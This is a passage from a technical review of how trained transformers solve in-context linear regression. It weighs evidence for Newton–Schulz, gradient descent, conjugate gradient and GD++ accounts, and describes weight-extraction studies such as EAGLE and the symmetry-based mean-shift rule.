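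The order reverses when the comparison uses induced weights. From layer 6 on, gradient descent's best match is slightly closer than Newton–Schulz's (0.978 against 0.974 at the last layer). Conjugate gradient equals or beats Newton–Schulz in error similarity at every layer in the table. These differences are too small to show which algorithm fits best, so the evidence for Newton–Schulz has to come from the step counts.

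The error measure also gives high scores too easily. At layers 1 and 2, the induced weights have almost no similarity to any solver's, so the model has not begun to solve the problem. Yet its errors there have a similarity of 0.92 with those of one Newton–Schulz step and 0.95 with those of one gradient step. The scores are high because a model that always answers zero makes errors of −y, and a solver that has barely started makes nearly the same errors.

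At the last layers, the measure gives high scores too easily for a different reason. With t examples, where t is below 20, the prompt contains no information about 20 − t directions of w. Every solver that starts from zero, like the best possible estimator, leaves those directions at zero. The squared error this causes averages 20 − t, for a total of 190 over the first 19 positions. In the same units, Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.4 with 20 examples and less with more, so the remaining 21 positions add at most about 8. More than 95 percent of the squared length of the error vector therefore comes from positions where all the candidates make nearly the same error. We expect any solver that ends up near least squares to have a final similarity of about 0.99.

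Fu and colleagues also cite as support that the model's induced weights lie close to the span of the example inputs, but this is equally true of gradient descent, conjugate gradient and ridge regression.

### One finding about speed

Since k Newton–Schulz steps from ηI equal 2^k gradient steps, if the number of Newton–Schulz steps that a model matches grows linearly with depth, the number of gradient steps it matches must grow exponentially. Fu and colleagues start Newton–Schulz from αS, which makes this relation approximate. Along an eigenvector of S with a small eigenvalue λ, k Newton–Schulz steps leave about exp(−2^k αλ²) of the error, and m gradient steps leave about exp(−mηλ). The smallest eigenvalue along which the solver has removed most of the error therefore shrinks as 2^(−k/2) for Newton–Schulz and as 1/m for gradient descent, so m has to grow as 2^(k/2) for the two to match.

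The heatmaps are roughly consistent with this estimate. Between layers 6 and 9, the Newton–Schulz match rises from 10 steps to 20, which predicts a 32-fold increase in gradient steps. The gradient descent match rises from about 50 steps to about 900, an 18-fold increase, though the grid is coarse and neighbouring values hardly differ. "Linear with Newton" and "exponential with gradient descent" are therefore nearly the same measurement. Both describe how quickly the model's error falls with depth, and many mechanisms could produce that speed. GD++, for example, converges at a similar rate without ever computing 2M − MSM.

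Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with labels from small two-layer neural networks instead of linear functions. Newton–Schulz cannot solve this task, because inverting S does not give the solution. The match with gradient descent was again exponential, but the similarities were much lower.

A model can also beat gradient descent by using a better first-order method. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies a model that writes its intermediate estimates into the prompt. It proves that such a model can learn heavy-ball momentum through training without being shown any heavy-ball iterates. The theorem assumes that prompt size grows faster than any power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed deviation from heavy-ball.

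We can test whether first-order steps could explain the 12-layer model by using the earlier random-matrix estimate for layers that update only the labels, each with the best fixed step size. After L such layers, at least 1/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the squared error remains with 40 examples, and at least 1/(L + 1) with 20. If the first two layers only prepare the tokens, ten are left for solving.

| Examples in the prompt | Ten best-tuned gradient steps | Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer |
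|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Ten well-tuned gradient steps could account for the final error with 40 examples but not with 20, so the strongest evidence against gradient steps comes from prompts with about as many examples as dimensions. On those prompts κ(S) is typically in the thousands, even though the inputs have identity covariance. Fu and colleagues compare the theoretical rates using the condition number of the covariance, κ ≈ 1, but κ(S) is about 34 even with 40 examples.

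### Three Newton steps in one layer

Three Newton–Schulz steps multiply the degree of the polynomial in S by eight, while a linear attention layer can at most triple it. Over the six layers from 3 to 9, three steps per layer would raise the degree by a factor of 262,144, compared with at most 729 for linear attention. For a general matrix, the construction by Giannou and colleagues needs two linear attention layers for a single step. To take three steps per layer, the trained model would need components that linear attention lacks.

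Softmax, layer normalization and MLPs are such components, and the limit on the degree does not apply to them.

The model may also need fewer powers of S than the comparison suggests, because every training prompt had inputs with identity covariance. For a given number of examples, the eigenvalues of S therefore follow a predictable distribution, and the weights can store polynomial coefficients that suit it. Newton–Schulz uses the same coefficients for any matrix, so it takes many steps that a polynomial tuned to this distribution could skip.

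Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of starting matrix. By the estimate above, Newton–Schulz needs about twice as many steps from αS as from ηI to reach the same small eigenvalues. If Fu and colleagues had started from ηI, they would have counted about one and a half steps per layer, which multiplies the degree by 2.8, just within what linear attention allows. Conjugate gradient makes the best use of each power of S, and in the table, the number of conjugate gradient steps that matches the model a little less than doubles per layer from layer 3 to layer 7. So the accuracy the model reaches does not require an eightfold increase in degree at each layer.

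Two details of the Newton–Schulz baseline make its step counts less certain. With the printed formula, α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, the error along the largest eigenvalue never shrinks, so the experiments presumably used a smaller α. The baseline also gets worse after 21 steps, and its similarity to the last layer drops to 0.990 by step 23. The rounding errors that double at every step on short prompts would explain this. If so, the last layers match 21 steps because the baseline is most accurate there.

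The rate of three steps per layer is also specific to one model. In a version with one head per layer instead of eight, the best-matching number of steps rose from about 6 at layer 6 to about 20 at layer 12, a little over two per layer. The final similarity was 0.992, nearly the same as with eight heads. These results fit a model that spreads the computation across its available layers better than they fit one that repeats a fixed update.

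### BFGS without conjugate gradient

The model matches BFGS linearly from layer 6 to layer 11. Fu and colleagues take this match, and the slower convergence of conjugate gradient, as further evidence that the model uses second-order information. But BFGS and conjugate gradient produce the same iterates when both use exact line search and BFGS starts with the identity matrix, so the difference in their convergence needs another explanation.

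Apart from rounding, no step-size rule could make BFGS, started from the identity, more accurate than conjugate gradient in the energy norm. The two methods can still differ under the paper's formulas, because its conjugate gradient chooses each step size to minimize the loss exactly, while the paper states neither a rule for BFGS's step size α_k nor a value for its starting matrix.

A poor step-size rule could still produce a straighter line. If BFGS makes little progress in its first steps and then catches up, the model's early layers match a higher number of BFGS steps, and the curve looks flatter from there on. Fu and colleagues observe something like this when they compare BFGS with Newton–Schulz directly. The relation becomes linear only after BFGS has taken enough steps.

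Their conjugate gradient baseline also behaves differently than it would in exact arithmetic, where it would finish by step 20 in 20 dimensions. In the heatmap, its similarity to the last layer keeps rising, from 0.987 at step 20 to 0.994 at step 36. Rounding errors on nearly singular prompts may be the reason. If it had finished by step 20, no layer would have matched more than 20 steps, about as many as the highest Newton–Schulz match. That range is too short to distinguish a straight line from an exponential. Repeating the experiment in several hundred dimensions would separate the two solvers much better, provided that the conjugate gradient baseline was accurate.

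### What a fitted readout can add

Fu and colleagues fit each readout to predict the labels as well as possible from one layer's activations. The readout therefore gives the best linear prediction available at that layer, which may be better than the estimate the next layer uses.

The two-example prompt shows how large this effect can be. After two steps of size 0.2, gradient descent has reached (0.36, 0.36), while the answer is (1, 1). Multiplying the estimate by 2.78 in the readout gives the right answer, and the same readout works for every two-dimensional prompt whose S has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The network would appear to solve the problem in two steps, although it was running plain gradient descent and 64 percent of the error remained before the readout.

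If the activations also contain earlier estimates, the readout can combine them. The right combination of plain gradient descent iterates gives a Chebyshev estimate, so the acceleration could come from the readout itself. The readout uses the same coefficients for every prompt, which works best when all prompts have similar eigenvalues, as they do here.

Because the readout is linear, it cannot multiply inputs together or introduce powers of S that the layers have not computed. The layers must therefore perform most of the computation reflected in the error curves. To measure how much the readout contributes, one could build a network that runs gradient descent exactly, fit the same kind of readout to each of its layers, and use the resulting predictions as a baseline.

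One can also derive the update from the weights. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) does this for a trained linear transformer and finds that the part of the update that transforms the data closely resembles Newton–Schulz. Unlike a match in speed, this is direct evidence about the mechanism, although the architecture is simpler than the one Fu and colleagues studied.

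### Deeper networks stop improving

If layers act as iterations of an optimizer, adding layers should keep reducing the error until rounding sets a limit. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. They trained separate softmax transformers of different depths, up to 64 layers, so their comparison does not depend on readouts from intermediate layers.

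At first, the error fell faster with depth than gradient descent's error falls with steps. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' result and suggests that the readouts did not cause the fast decrease. But networks with 64 layers were hardly better than those with 32, and the mean squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept reducing the error until it reached the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, almost a million times lower.

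On a typical prompt of this size, κ(S) is about 9, and gradient descent with the best step size multiplies the squared error by 0.64 per step. If a network took one plain gradient step per layer, its squared error would fall below 10⁻⁸ at layer 42 and reach about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at layer 64. With one Newton–Schulz step per layer, the error would fall this low in far fewer layers. The deep networks therefore do not carry out either solver accurately from the first layer to the last.

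Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. They break gradient descent and Newton's method down into copying between positions, applying linear maps and multiplying numbers. When they trained transformers on each operation separately, two layers were enough for copying and for linear maps, with an error of about 10⁻⁸, but eight layers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. Wider layers, more heads and larger MLPs helped little, and a thousand times more training reduced the error by a factor of only 100 to 1,000.

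They also prove that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot square its inputs exactly for all values. Its output is a weighted average of values that are linear in the input, so if every input becomes ten times larger, the output can grow only about tenfold, while the square grows a hundredfold. The outputs of standard MLPs grow no faster, so stacking layers does not remove the limit. Over a bounded range of inputs, though, a network can approximate multiplication, and how well it does so depends on its size and training.

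Approximate multiplication could explain an error that stalls instead of growing. Gradient descent recalculates the residual from the examples at each step, so later layers would correct most of the earlier layers' mistakes. The remaining error would depend on how accurately the last few layers multiply. Other self-correcting solvers would stall in the same way, so the stall is weak evidence of which one a network approximates.

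### Does training reward more accuracy?

Fu and colleagues' model also converges more slowly in its last layers. They suggest that training does little to make these layers run the algorithm accurately, because the error is already very small. If so, a stall reflects the limits of the training signal, and the network might have learned a more accurate solver with a more demanding loss.

Some of Liu and colleagues' results support a version of this reply. They replaced softmax attention with BaseConv, a layer that multiplies its input element by element with a convolution of that input. BaseConv can multiply exactly, and a 100-layer BaseConv network with hand-set weights ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³. But BaseConv models trained on least squares in the usual way did not learn an accurate solver, even though the architecture can express one. Small models did as badly as transformers,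 and the largest did 100 times worse than transformers of the same size.

They identify noise in training as the main obstacle to lower error. Each training step estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of prompts. Once the error is very low, estimates from different batches point in almost unrelated directions, and the loss stops improving. With a learning rate that adapts to this noise and with averaged updates, three-layer BaseConv and linear attention models learned to output the least-squares gradient with an error of about 10⁻¹³. But these models were given the correct gradient as a training target. A single network could learn at most four gradient descent steps at once before training became unstable.

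The BaseConv comparison does not rule out the architecture as a source of error, because the models that Liu and colleagues trained on least squares kept the other parts of a standard transformer. On the simpler gradient task, adding MLPs and layer normalization back to BaseConv raised the error by a factor of up to a million.

Vladymyrov and colleagues' seven-layer linear attention network, trained only on the error of its final prediction, reached an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹² on noiseless prompts. Its layers multiply exactly and contain no MLPs or normalization. Training with a squared-error loss can therefore reward accuracy below 10⁻⁸, and can drive some networks' error far below the level at which the softmax transformers stalled. A lack of incentive explains at most part of that stall.

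One could test how much the training loss contributes to the stall by training the same softmax transformers on the logarithm of the error, which rewards each tenfold improvement equally. If they still stalled near 10⁻⁸, the cause would have to be the architecture or the noise in training.

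## What do ill-conditioned and rescaled problems show?

The candidate solvers differ most in how the condition number affects their speed. Making κ(S) a hundred times larger multiplies gradient descent's step count by a hundred but adds only about seven steps to Newton–Schulz. A 12-layer transformer that solves ill-conditioned prompts is therefore not taking one plain gradient step per layer. Which other algorithms it might be running depends on how the experimenter made the prompts ill-conditioned.

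### One covariance or many

If every prompt has the same covariance Σ, as in each of Ahn and colleagues' training runs, the weights can store Σ⁻¹ as a fixed preconditioner, which removes most of the difficulty caused by ill-conditioning.

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyzes, for very long prompts, a looped linear attention network that updates only the labels. With a fixed Σ, one layer can reach zero error however large κ(Σ) is, and more layers don't help.

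This solution breaks when the covariance changes. If the new covariance is Σ′, each loop multiplies the error by I − Σ⁻¹Σ′, which is zero only when Σ′ = Σ. In two dimensions with κ(Σ) = 100, rotating the covariance by just over four degrees makes the estimate diverge over repeated loops. With κ(Σ) = 9, it takes a rotation of about 15 degrees.

If each prompt has its own randomly rotated covariance, no single stored matrix can suit them all. Bordelon and colleagues prove that training from zero weights then produces a multiple of the identity, so the network runs plain gradient descent. In this setting, depth helps even on infinitely long prompts. In their analysis, even when each layer has its own weights, layers that start with equal step sizes keep them equal throughout training, so training never reaches the varied Chebyshev step sizes that the network could express.

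The theorem assumes a model that can write only to the label slots, which rules out GD++ in advance. It therefore does not imply that transformers in general learn plain gradient descent when covariances vary. If a network can also rewrite its inputs, varying the covariance rules out a fixed preconditioner but still allows any prompt-dependent method.

### Half the eigenvalues at 100, half at 1

Fu and colleagues repeated their 20-dimensional experiment with κ(Σ) = 100, drawing a new covariance Σ for every prompt. Each Σ had ten eigenvalues of 100, ten of 1, and random eigenvectors. The transformer's last layer best matched 20 or 21 Newton–Schulz steps, about as many as with identity covariance, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. They conclude that the model uses second-order information, and correctly point out that no fixed preconditioner would work across prompts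 with different covariances.

The similarity scores are nearly the same for both solvers. In the heatmap of errors, the last layer's similarity is 0.988 with Newton–Schulz and 0.986 with gradient descent after 3,000 steps. The heatmap ends there, with the gradient descent score still rising. For induced weights, the scores are 0.935 and 0.933. As with identity covariance, the evidence that distinguishes the solvers comes from the step counts.

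The count stays at about 21, but this is limited evidence because the heatmap could not have shown an increase. With 40 examples, κ(S) is typically above a thousand here, compared with about 34 for identity covariance, so Newton–Schulz started from αS should need about ten more steps to solve these prompts equally well. But the baseline itself gets worse after 21 steps in both experiments. Here, its similarity to the last layer drops to 0.975 by step 23.

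The error measure also gives little weight to the directions that make the problem hard. The ten weak directions, those with eigenvalue 1, contribute only about 1 percent of the variance of the labels. On a very long prompt, one gradient step with a step size of 1/100 would remove 99 percent of the squared prediction error while leaving half of w almost entirely wrong. Short prompts dominate the measure too. By a random-matrix estimate, about 96 percent of the squared length of a least-squares solver's error vector comes from positions with ten examples or fewer. Those examples are barely enough to determine the ten strong directions, so they provide little information about the weak ones.

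Comparing induced weights treats all directions equally, so it is a stricter test. By this measure, the last layer's similarity to Newton–Schulz fell from 0.974 with identity covariance to 0.935 here.

In the middle layers, from layer 4 to layer 7, the best match rises from about 5 Newton–Schulz steps to 18, more than four per layer. With identity covariance, it rose from 5 to 14 over the same layers. So the rate per layer depends on the prompts as well as the architecture, which would make sense if training fits each layer's coefficients to the eigenvalues that occur at that layer.

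A two-level spectrum also gives conjugate gradient its greatest advantage, since the method needs only one step per distinct eigenvalue. With 40 examples, the eigenvalues of S scatter around the two levels, so conjugate gradient would take more than two steps, but never more than 20 in exact arithmetic. Fu and colleagues ran BFGS and L-BFGS on these prompts and found a linear match with BFGS from layer 4 to layer 11. They show conjugate gradient only for identity covariance, so the comparison most favourable to it is missing.

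On very long prompts, the two levels would also allow the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which two layers store the step sizes 1/100 and 1. The scatter prevents this at 40 examples, but varying the eigenvalues from prompt to prompt would rule it out more safely.

### Scaling and rotation

Some changes to a prompt have a known effect on the right answer, whatever the condition number. If all the labels become ten times larger, the prediction should too. If the example inputs and labels both become ten times larger, w stays the same, so the prediction for an unchanged query should too. Rotating all the inputs, including the query, should not change the prediction either.

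Every classical solver meets these requirements once it has converged. The table shows which ones also meet them at every step along the way.

| Change to the prompt | Gradient descent with stored step sizes | With a fixed preconditioner as well | Conjugate gradient | Newton–Schulz with α computed from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels × 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example inputs and labels × 10 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
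| All inputs rotated | Yes | Only if it is a multiple of the identity | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues tested the first of these changes. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions, with the largest singular value of X and κ(X) both set to 5. They then multiplied the hidden vector by ten, which made the labels ten times larger too. The transformer's mean squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸, while gradient descent with the same number of steps kept about the same precision.

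If any solver in the table were stopped after a fixed number of steps, its squared error would grow by a factor of 100, because its estimate scales with the labels. The transformer's error grew a million times more than that. The change does not affect S, so the result counts equally against gradient descent, conjugate gradient and Newton–Schulz. The transformer might still approximate one of them on labels of the size used in training, but it does not run any of them as a general procedure.

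Layer normalization is one possible cause, because a larger label shrinks the other contents of a vector when it is normalized. But it can't be the only cause. Liu and colleagues' three-layer linear attention model, which outputs the least-squares gradient, was nearly as brittle as the transformer even though it has no normalization or MLPs. When they applied it repeatedly, its estimates eventually diverged.

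High-degree polynomial terms may explain that failure. When the labels and the current estimate grow tenfold, so does the correct gradient, but a stray cubic term grows a thousandfold. Three linear attention layers can produce terms up to degree 27, which may be too small to notice in training but still ruin the output on larger labels. Three BaseConv layers reach only degree 8, which may partly explain why the BaseConv model's error grew 10,000 times less than the transformer's.

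The second change in the table, rescaling, causes large errors in whole classes of networks. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) study networks of L linear or ReLU attention layers that update only the labels. They prove that for any weights and any noiseless prompt, multiplying the inputs and labels by some factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct value.

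With linear attention, the prediction is a polynomial in the scaling factor and equals zero when the factor is zero, so it cannot stay constant as the factor grows. The Chebyshev bound from earlier gives a tighter limit, under which a 12-layer network must fail in this way before the inputs have grown twelvefold. Conjugate gradient avoids the problem because it uses division, so its predictions are not limited to polynomials.

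### Coefficients fitted to the training prompts

For a network with stored coefficients, a wide range of scales across prompts is as hard to handle as a wide range of eigenvalues within one prompt. Gatmiry and colleagues quantify this for networks that must handle every S with eigenvalues between α and β. The required depth is at least on the order of √(β/α) with label-only layers, and log(β/α) with layers that can also rewrite the inputs. These limits apply even if each prompt is perfectly conditioned.

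A deep network can also fit the training spectrum too closely. Gatmiry and colleagues construct training distributions on which an L-layer network reaches zero loss but makes a large error on a different test distribution, even though the difference between the two distributions shrinks as 9⁻ᴸ. Looped networks are more robust because repeating one layer limits the polynomials they can compute. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that looped networks generalize to most other distributions over the same range of eigenvalues, provided training includes enough prompts with large eigenvalues.

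More loops can make a looped model generalise better even after its training error has stopped improving. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear attention model that updates its estimate k times with the same weights. The analysis assumes infinitely long prompts and an input covariance of γI, a multiple of the identity, with only two values of γ used in training. For every even k, the best weights achieve zero error on both values. As k grows, the error on values between them falls and the weights approach those of plain gradient descent.

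Suppose the two training scales are γ = 1 and γ = 100. With two updates, the fraction of the error left at scale γ is (1 − γ)(1 − γ/100), which is zero at both. At the untrained scale γ = 50.5 it is −24.5, so the squared error is 600 times what it would be if the model always answered zero. Reducing the squared error at that scale to 1 percent of the always-zero level takes 120 updates. A test at only the two training scales would not distinguish 2 updates from 120.

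Each prompt in this analysis has a perfectly conditioned covariance, so the theorem concerns new scales rather than ill-conditioning. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in looped transformers trained on a retrieval task. Accuracy on familiar inputs levelled off after about two loops, but accuracy on held-out inputs kept improving until about 44 loops.

Looping doesn't guarantee that a transformer learns a general solver. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) trained looped models on linear regression, then tested them on inputs with a skewed covariance and on inputs scaled by three. It concludes that the models had not learned an algorithm that works for any input distribution, but that they favoured simpler solutions than unlooped models did.

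### A better test

A more decisive experiment would set the eigenvalues of S exactly and draw new eigenvectors for every prompt. To raise κ(S), it would lower the smallest eigenvalue and keep the largest at its training value, so that stored step sizes don't become too large. The labels should keep their usual size, because Liu and colleagues' transformer handled larger ones badly. The hidden w should be larger along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels.

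The experimenter would then vary the condition number and the shape of the spectrum separately. The table gives the number of steps each solver needs to cut the error to a millionth, with the solver's constants tuned to the spectrum. S has five distinct eigenvalues in the middle column and only two, the smallest and the largest, in the other columns.

| Solver | κ(S) = 100, two levels | κ(S) = 100, five levels | κ(S) = 10,000, two levels |
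|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 691 | 691 | 69,078 |
| Chebyshev, tuned to the whole range | 73 | 73 | 726 |
| Conjugate gradient | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Newton–Schulz from ηI | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| GD++ with a gradient step in every layer | 10 | 10 | 16 |

A trained network cannot retune its constants or add layers for a harder prompt, so its final error may not reveal these differences. Suppose each solver is tuned to eigenvalues between 1 and 100 and stops after the number of steps in the first column. If the smallest eigenvalue is then lowered to 0.01, gradient descent leaves 87 percent of the error along that direction, Chebyshev 93 percent, Newton–Schulz 82 percent and GD++ 77 percent, while conjugate gradient still removes all of it. A network that failed on such prompts could therefore be running any of the first four.

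Looped models make the comparison easier because the experimenter can run extra loops at test time. If each loop performs one step, a model that runs Newton–Schulz should recover after about seven more loops, while one that runs gradient descent would need more than 68,000.

In an ordinary network, one can instead work out the weight vector implied by each layer's predictions and plot the fraction of error left along each eigenvector against its eigenvalue. The readouts should be fitted on the training spectra and then frozen, so that they can't adapt to the new ones. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 and a layer has removed half the error at eigenvalue 10:

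| Eigenvalue | Gradient descent, or Newton–Schulz from ηI | Newton–Schulz from αS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The starting matrix changes the shape of the curve, so we could use this measurement to tell whether a network follows the version of Newton–Schulz that Fu and colleagues used as their baseline. Gradient descent and Newton–Schulz started from ηI have the same curve and differ only in how fast it moves towards smaller eigenvalues from layer to layer. GD++ should also improve the condition number of the network's transformed inputs.

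Conjugate gradient has no single curve, because it recomputes its coefficients for each problem. If the experimenter keeps one eigenvalue fixed and moves the others, the error that conjugate gradient leaves along the fixed eigenvalue's eigenvector should change. With gradient descent, the Chebyshev method or GD++, that error should stay the same if the coefficients are stored, because these methods then treat each eigenvector independently.

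## Which algorithms have been read out of trained weights?

The comparisons so far start from a list of known solvers and look for the one whose predictions are most similar to the network's. Another method starts from the weights. Researchers simplify them until they can write a layer's update in one or two lines, check that the simplified network still behaves like the original, and then try to identify the algorithm. This can reveal an algorithm that wasn't on the list.

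Patrick Lutz and colleagues at Boston University have applied the method to three kinds of attention-only network. They examine two matrix products in each layer. The first, W_QK, is the product of the query and key matrices. It captures their full effect on the output, because queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. The second, W_VP, is the product of the value and projection matrices, and it determines what a token receives from the tokens it attends to. If both products are simple, the layer's update is also simple.

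### EAGLE

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* trains linear attention to fill in the missing corner of a 20 × 20 matrix. The first 18 columns are complete, and the last two lack their bottom two entries. If we treat the top 18 entries of each column as an input and the bottom two as its labels, the task is linear regression with 18 examples and two queries. The matrices have rank 10, apart from noise in half of them. Their condition number is about 10³, which corresponds to κ(X), so κ(S) is about 10⁶.

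They simplified the trained weights in four steps:

1. They cut the number of attention heads per layer from eight to one, which had little effect on the error.
2. They set to zero every entry of W_QK and W_VP that was smaller than 1.5 times the average entry size.
3. They replaced the entries of each matrix with two or three shared values, and confirmed that the network performed as well as before.
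4. They looked for a pattern in how these values change from layer to layer.

What remained were multiples of the identity, and ten training runs gave the same pattern. Two numbers per layer, here called a and c, then describe the whole update. For one label and one query, it is:

- For each example, x_i becomes x_i − aSx_i and y_i becomes y_i − a(b·x_i).
- For the query, x_query becomes x_query − cSx_query, and its label slot falls by c(b·x_query).

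Each layer recalculates S and b = Xᵀy from the current examples. Lutz and colleagues call the rule EAGLE, for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation.

The first line subtracts a combination of all the examples, labels included, from each example, so the new examples still satisfy y = w·x with the same w. The second line subtracts a combination of examples from the query. Subtracting a part v from the query lowers its label slot by w·v, so when the query reaches zero, the slot holds the negative of the answer.

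On the two-example prompt with query (1, 2), let the first layer use a = 1/13 and c = 1/9, and the second c = 169/144:

| | Examples, each with its label | Query | Label slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 0) with 3; (0, 1) with 1 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (0.92, 0) with 0.92; (0, 0.92) with 0.92 | (0, 1.78) | −1.22 |
| After layer 2 | no longer needed | (0, 0) | −3 |

Like EAGLE, GD++ has two step sizes per layer. EAGLE uses one for the examples and the other for the query, while GD++ uses one for all inputs and the other for all labels. If GD++ uses step size a for inputs and c for labels, the two rules make the same prediction at every layer. But GD++ leaves the residuals of the current estimate in the examples' label slots, while EAGLE leaves labels that match the transformed inputs.

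EAGLE converges as fast as GD++ because their predictions agree. Lutz and colleagues prove the same O(log κ + log log 1/ε) bound for EAGLE when a = 1/(3σ_max²) and c = 1/σ_max², where σ_max is the largest singular value of the current inputs.

### Which Newton–Schulz?

With that choice of a, and with the inputs rescaled after each layer so that σ_max = 1, the update of the examples becomes

X ← ½X(3I − XᵀX).

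The paper identifies this as the Newton–Schulz iteration for matrix inversion. Numerical analysts do call it Newton–Schulz, but it differs from the update M ← 2M − MSM that Fu and colleagues compared with their transformer. The iteration here drives every singular value of X to 1, and its combined effect on the inputs approaches multiplication by the inverse square root of S. The inverse appears only in the dot product of two transformed inputs, since each contributes one inverse square root.

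The extraction therefore shows that training can produce a solver with Newton-like speed, but not that any layer computes 2M − MSM. A search for a stored estimate of S⁻¹ in this network would fail.

### How closely the rule fits

Lutz and colleagues compared all the activations of the extracted rule and the trained network over four layers. The mean squared difference per entry was never above 6 × 10⁻⁴, while the entries of the input matrix have a mean square of about 0.1, so the rule accounts for nearly all of what the layers do. But the network's own squared prediction error is only about 10⁻³. When they also fixed the ratio c/a at 1.92 in every layer, the predictions changed by 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ in mean square, about a third of that error. The rule therefore explains most of how the network reaches its predictions, but other effects could contribute to their final accuracy.

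EAGLE is called parameter-free because it calculates its step sizes from each prompt's σ_max. The trained network can't do this because its weights store one pair of step sizes, a and c, per layer. Training matched them to the largest σ_max² in a batch of 1,024 matrices. Relative to that maximum, a is about 1 and c about 1.9. A rough estimate based on how the matrices were drawn puts the maximum at three to four times the typical value, so on a typical prompt the learned a is close to the theorem's one third.

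On the largest prompts, c is close to 2, the limit beyond which a step increases the error. The training loss occasionally spiked, which Lutz and colleagues attribute to matrices with unusually large norms. We would expect stored step sizes to fail this way, so the spikes support their interpretation of the weights.

It also means that the good results reported for EAGLE on 240-dimensional problems come from the cleaned-up algorithm, which estimates σ_max for each problem. Four layers are also too few to get near the theorem's fast phase. At the theorem's step size, each layer reduces κ(X) by a factor of at most 1.5, so it takes about 17 layers to even out singular values that initially differ by a factor of 1,000.

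EAGLE matched the activations more closely in two modified versions of the network than in the original. The first limited queries and keys to five dimensions, a restriction similar to the small attention heads of ordinary transformers. The network then applied the same update to what looked like a random five-dimensional projection of the examples. The second divided the examples among several heads. Each head ran the update on its own share, and the network averaged the results for the query.

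### The case against calling it gradient descent

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* gives two reasons for rejecting the name "preconditioned gradient descent". First, gradient descent searches for a parameter w, but nothing in the training indicated that one exists. Second, accounts based on preconditioning describe a network that first improves the conditioning of the data and then takes a gradient step, whereas the trained network does both in every layer.

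The first reason concerns how the network learned, which doesn't settle what it computes. The paper itself derives an equivalent version of EAGLE that updates an explicit w by

w ← w + c(b − Sw),

where S and b come from the transformed examples. This is a gradient step, and its w gives the same predictions as EAGLE at every layer. Anyone who prefers to describe the network as searching for w can do so without error.

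The second reason applies more strongly to some accounts than to others. Vladymyrov and colleagues' proof for GD++ separates the phases, because only the last layer takes a gradient step, and trained networks evidently don't follow that schedule. But GD++ as von Oswald and colleagues described it updates inputs and labels together in every layer, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

### Imposing symmetry to make weights readable

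Algorithms are harder to read out of softmax attention weights. A network can store the same information in a different coordinate system at each layer, so its weights may look disordered even when it runs a simple algorithm. Lutz, Haris and colleagues dealt with this in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) by changing how they trained the network.

Their task is three-class classification. Each prompt has 64 examples, each with seven input coordinates, and the correct class is the one whose hidden direction has the largest dot product with the input. Renumbering the coordinates or renaming the classes doesn't change the problem, so at every layer of every training pass they randomly shuffled the input coordinates and the class labels, ran the attention, and undid the shuffle before adding the result to the residual stream.

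A fixed shuffle would have no effect, because the weights could absorb it. Because the shuffle changes each time, the layer has to work for every ordering, which pushes the weights towards forms that treat all coordinates alike. After training, the weights are so nearly symmetric that the network works without the shuffles.

Each matrix then reduces to two numbers, one for inputs and one for labels. The extracted layer works as follows:

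1. It scores each pair of tokens by a weighted sum of the dot product of their inputs and the dot product of their labels, after subtracting the average over classes from each label.
2. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights.
3. Every token adds a multiple of the weighted average input to its own input, and a multiple of the weighted average label to its own label.

Lutz and colleagues compare this to mean shift, a clustering method in which each point repeatedly moves towards the average of similar points. In the version they analyse, the scores depend mainly on the labels, and all the multiples are positive. Each example then averages mostly with others in its class, the classes move apart, and the query moves towards the class it most resembles.

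### Did the shuffles change the algorithm?

The extraction is only informative about ordinary transformers if a network trained without shuffles works the same way. Lutz and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same prompts in three respects:

- The probabilities they gave to the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98, after averaging over five training runs.
- The sensitivity of their outputs to small changes in the query had a rank correlation above 0.95.
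- The influence of each example on the outputs had a rank correlation of about 0.8.

By these measures, a network trained with shuffles was about as similar to an ordinary network as two ordinary networks were to each other. The correlations in sensitivity and influence fell to nearly zero when the responses came from different prompts. The two kinds of network also matched in accuracy at depths from 2 to 16 layers and across a range of dimensions and prompt lengths.

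They conclude that the shuffles preserve the learned algorithm. But all three measures compare only the function from prompt to output, and different algorithms can compute the same function, as solvers do once they converge. The evidence is somewhat better here because these networks are shallow and make mistakes, and two different algorithms are less likely to make the same mistakes than to give the same correct answers. Comparing the intermediate layers would be a more direct test.

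The simplified rule also loses some detail. Its outputs match the ordinary network's with an R² of about 0.9, compared with about 0.96 for the full network trained with shuffles.

### Is the classification rule a gradient method?

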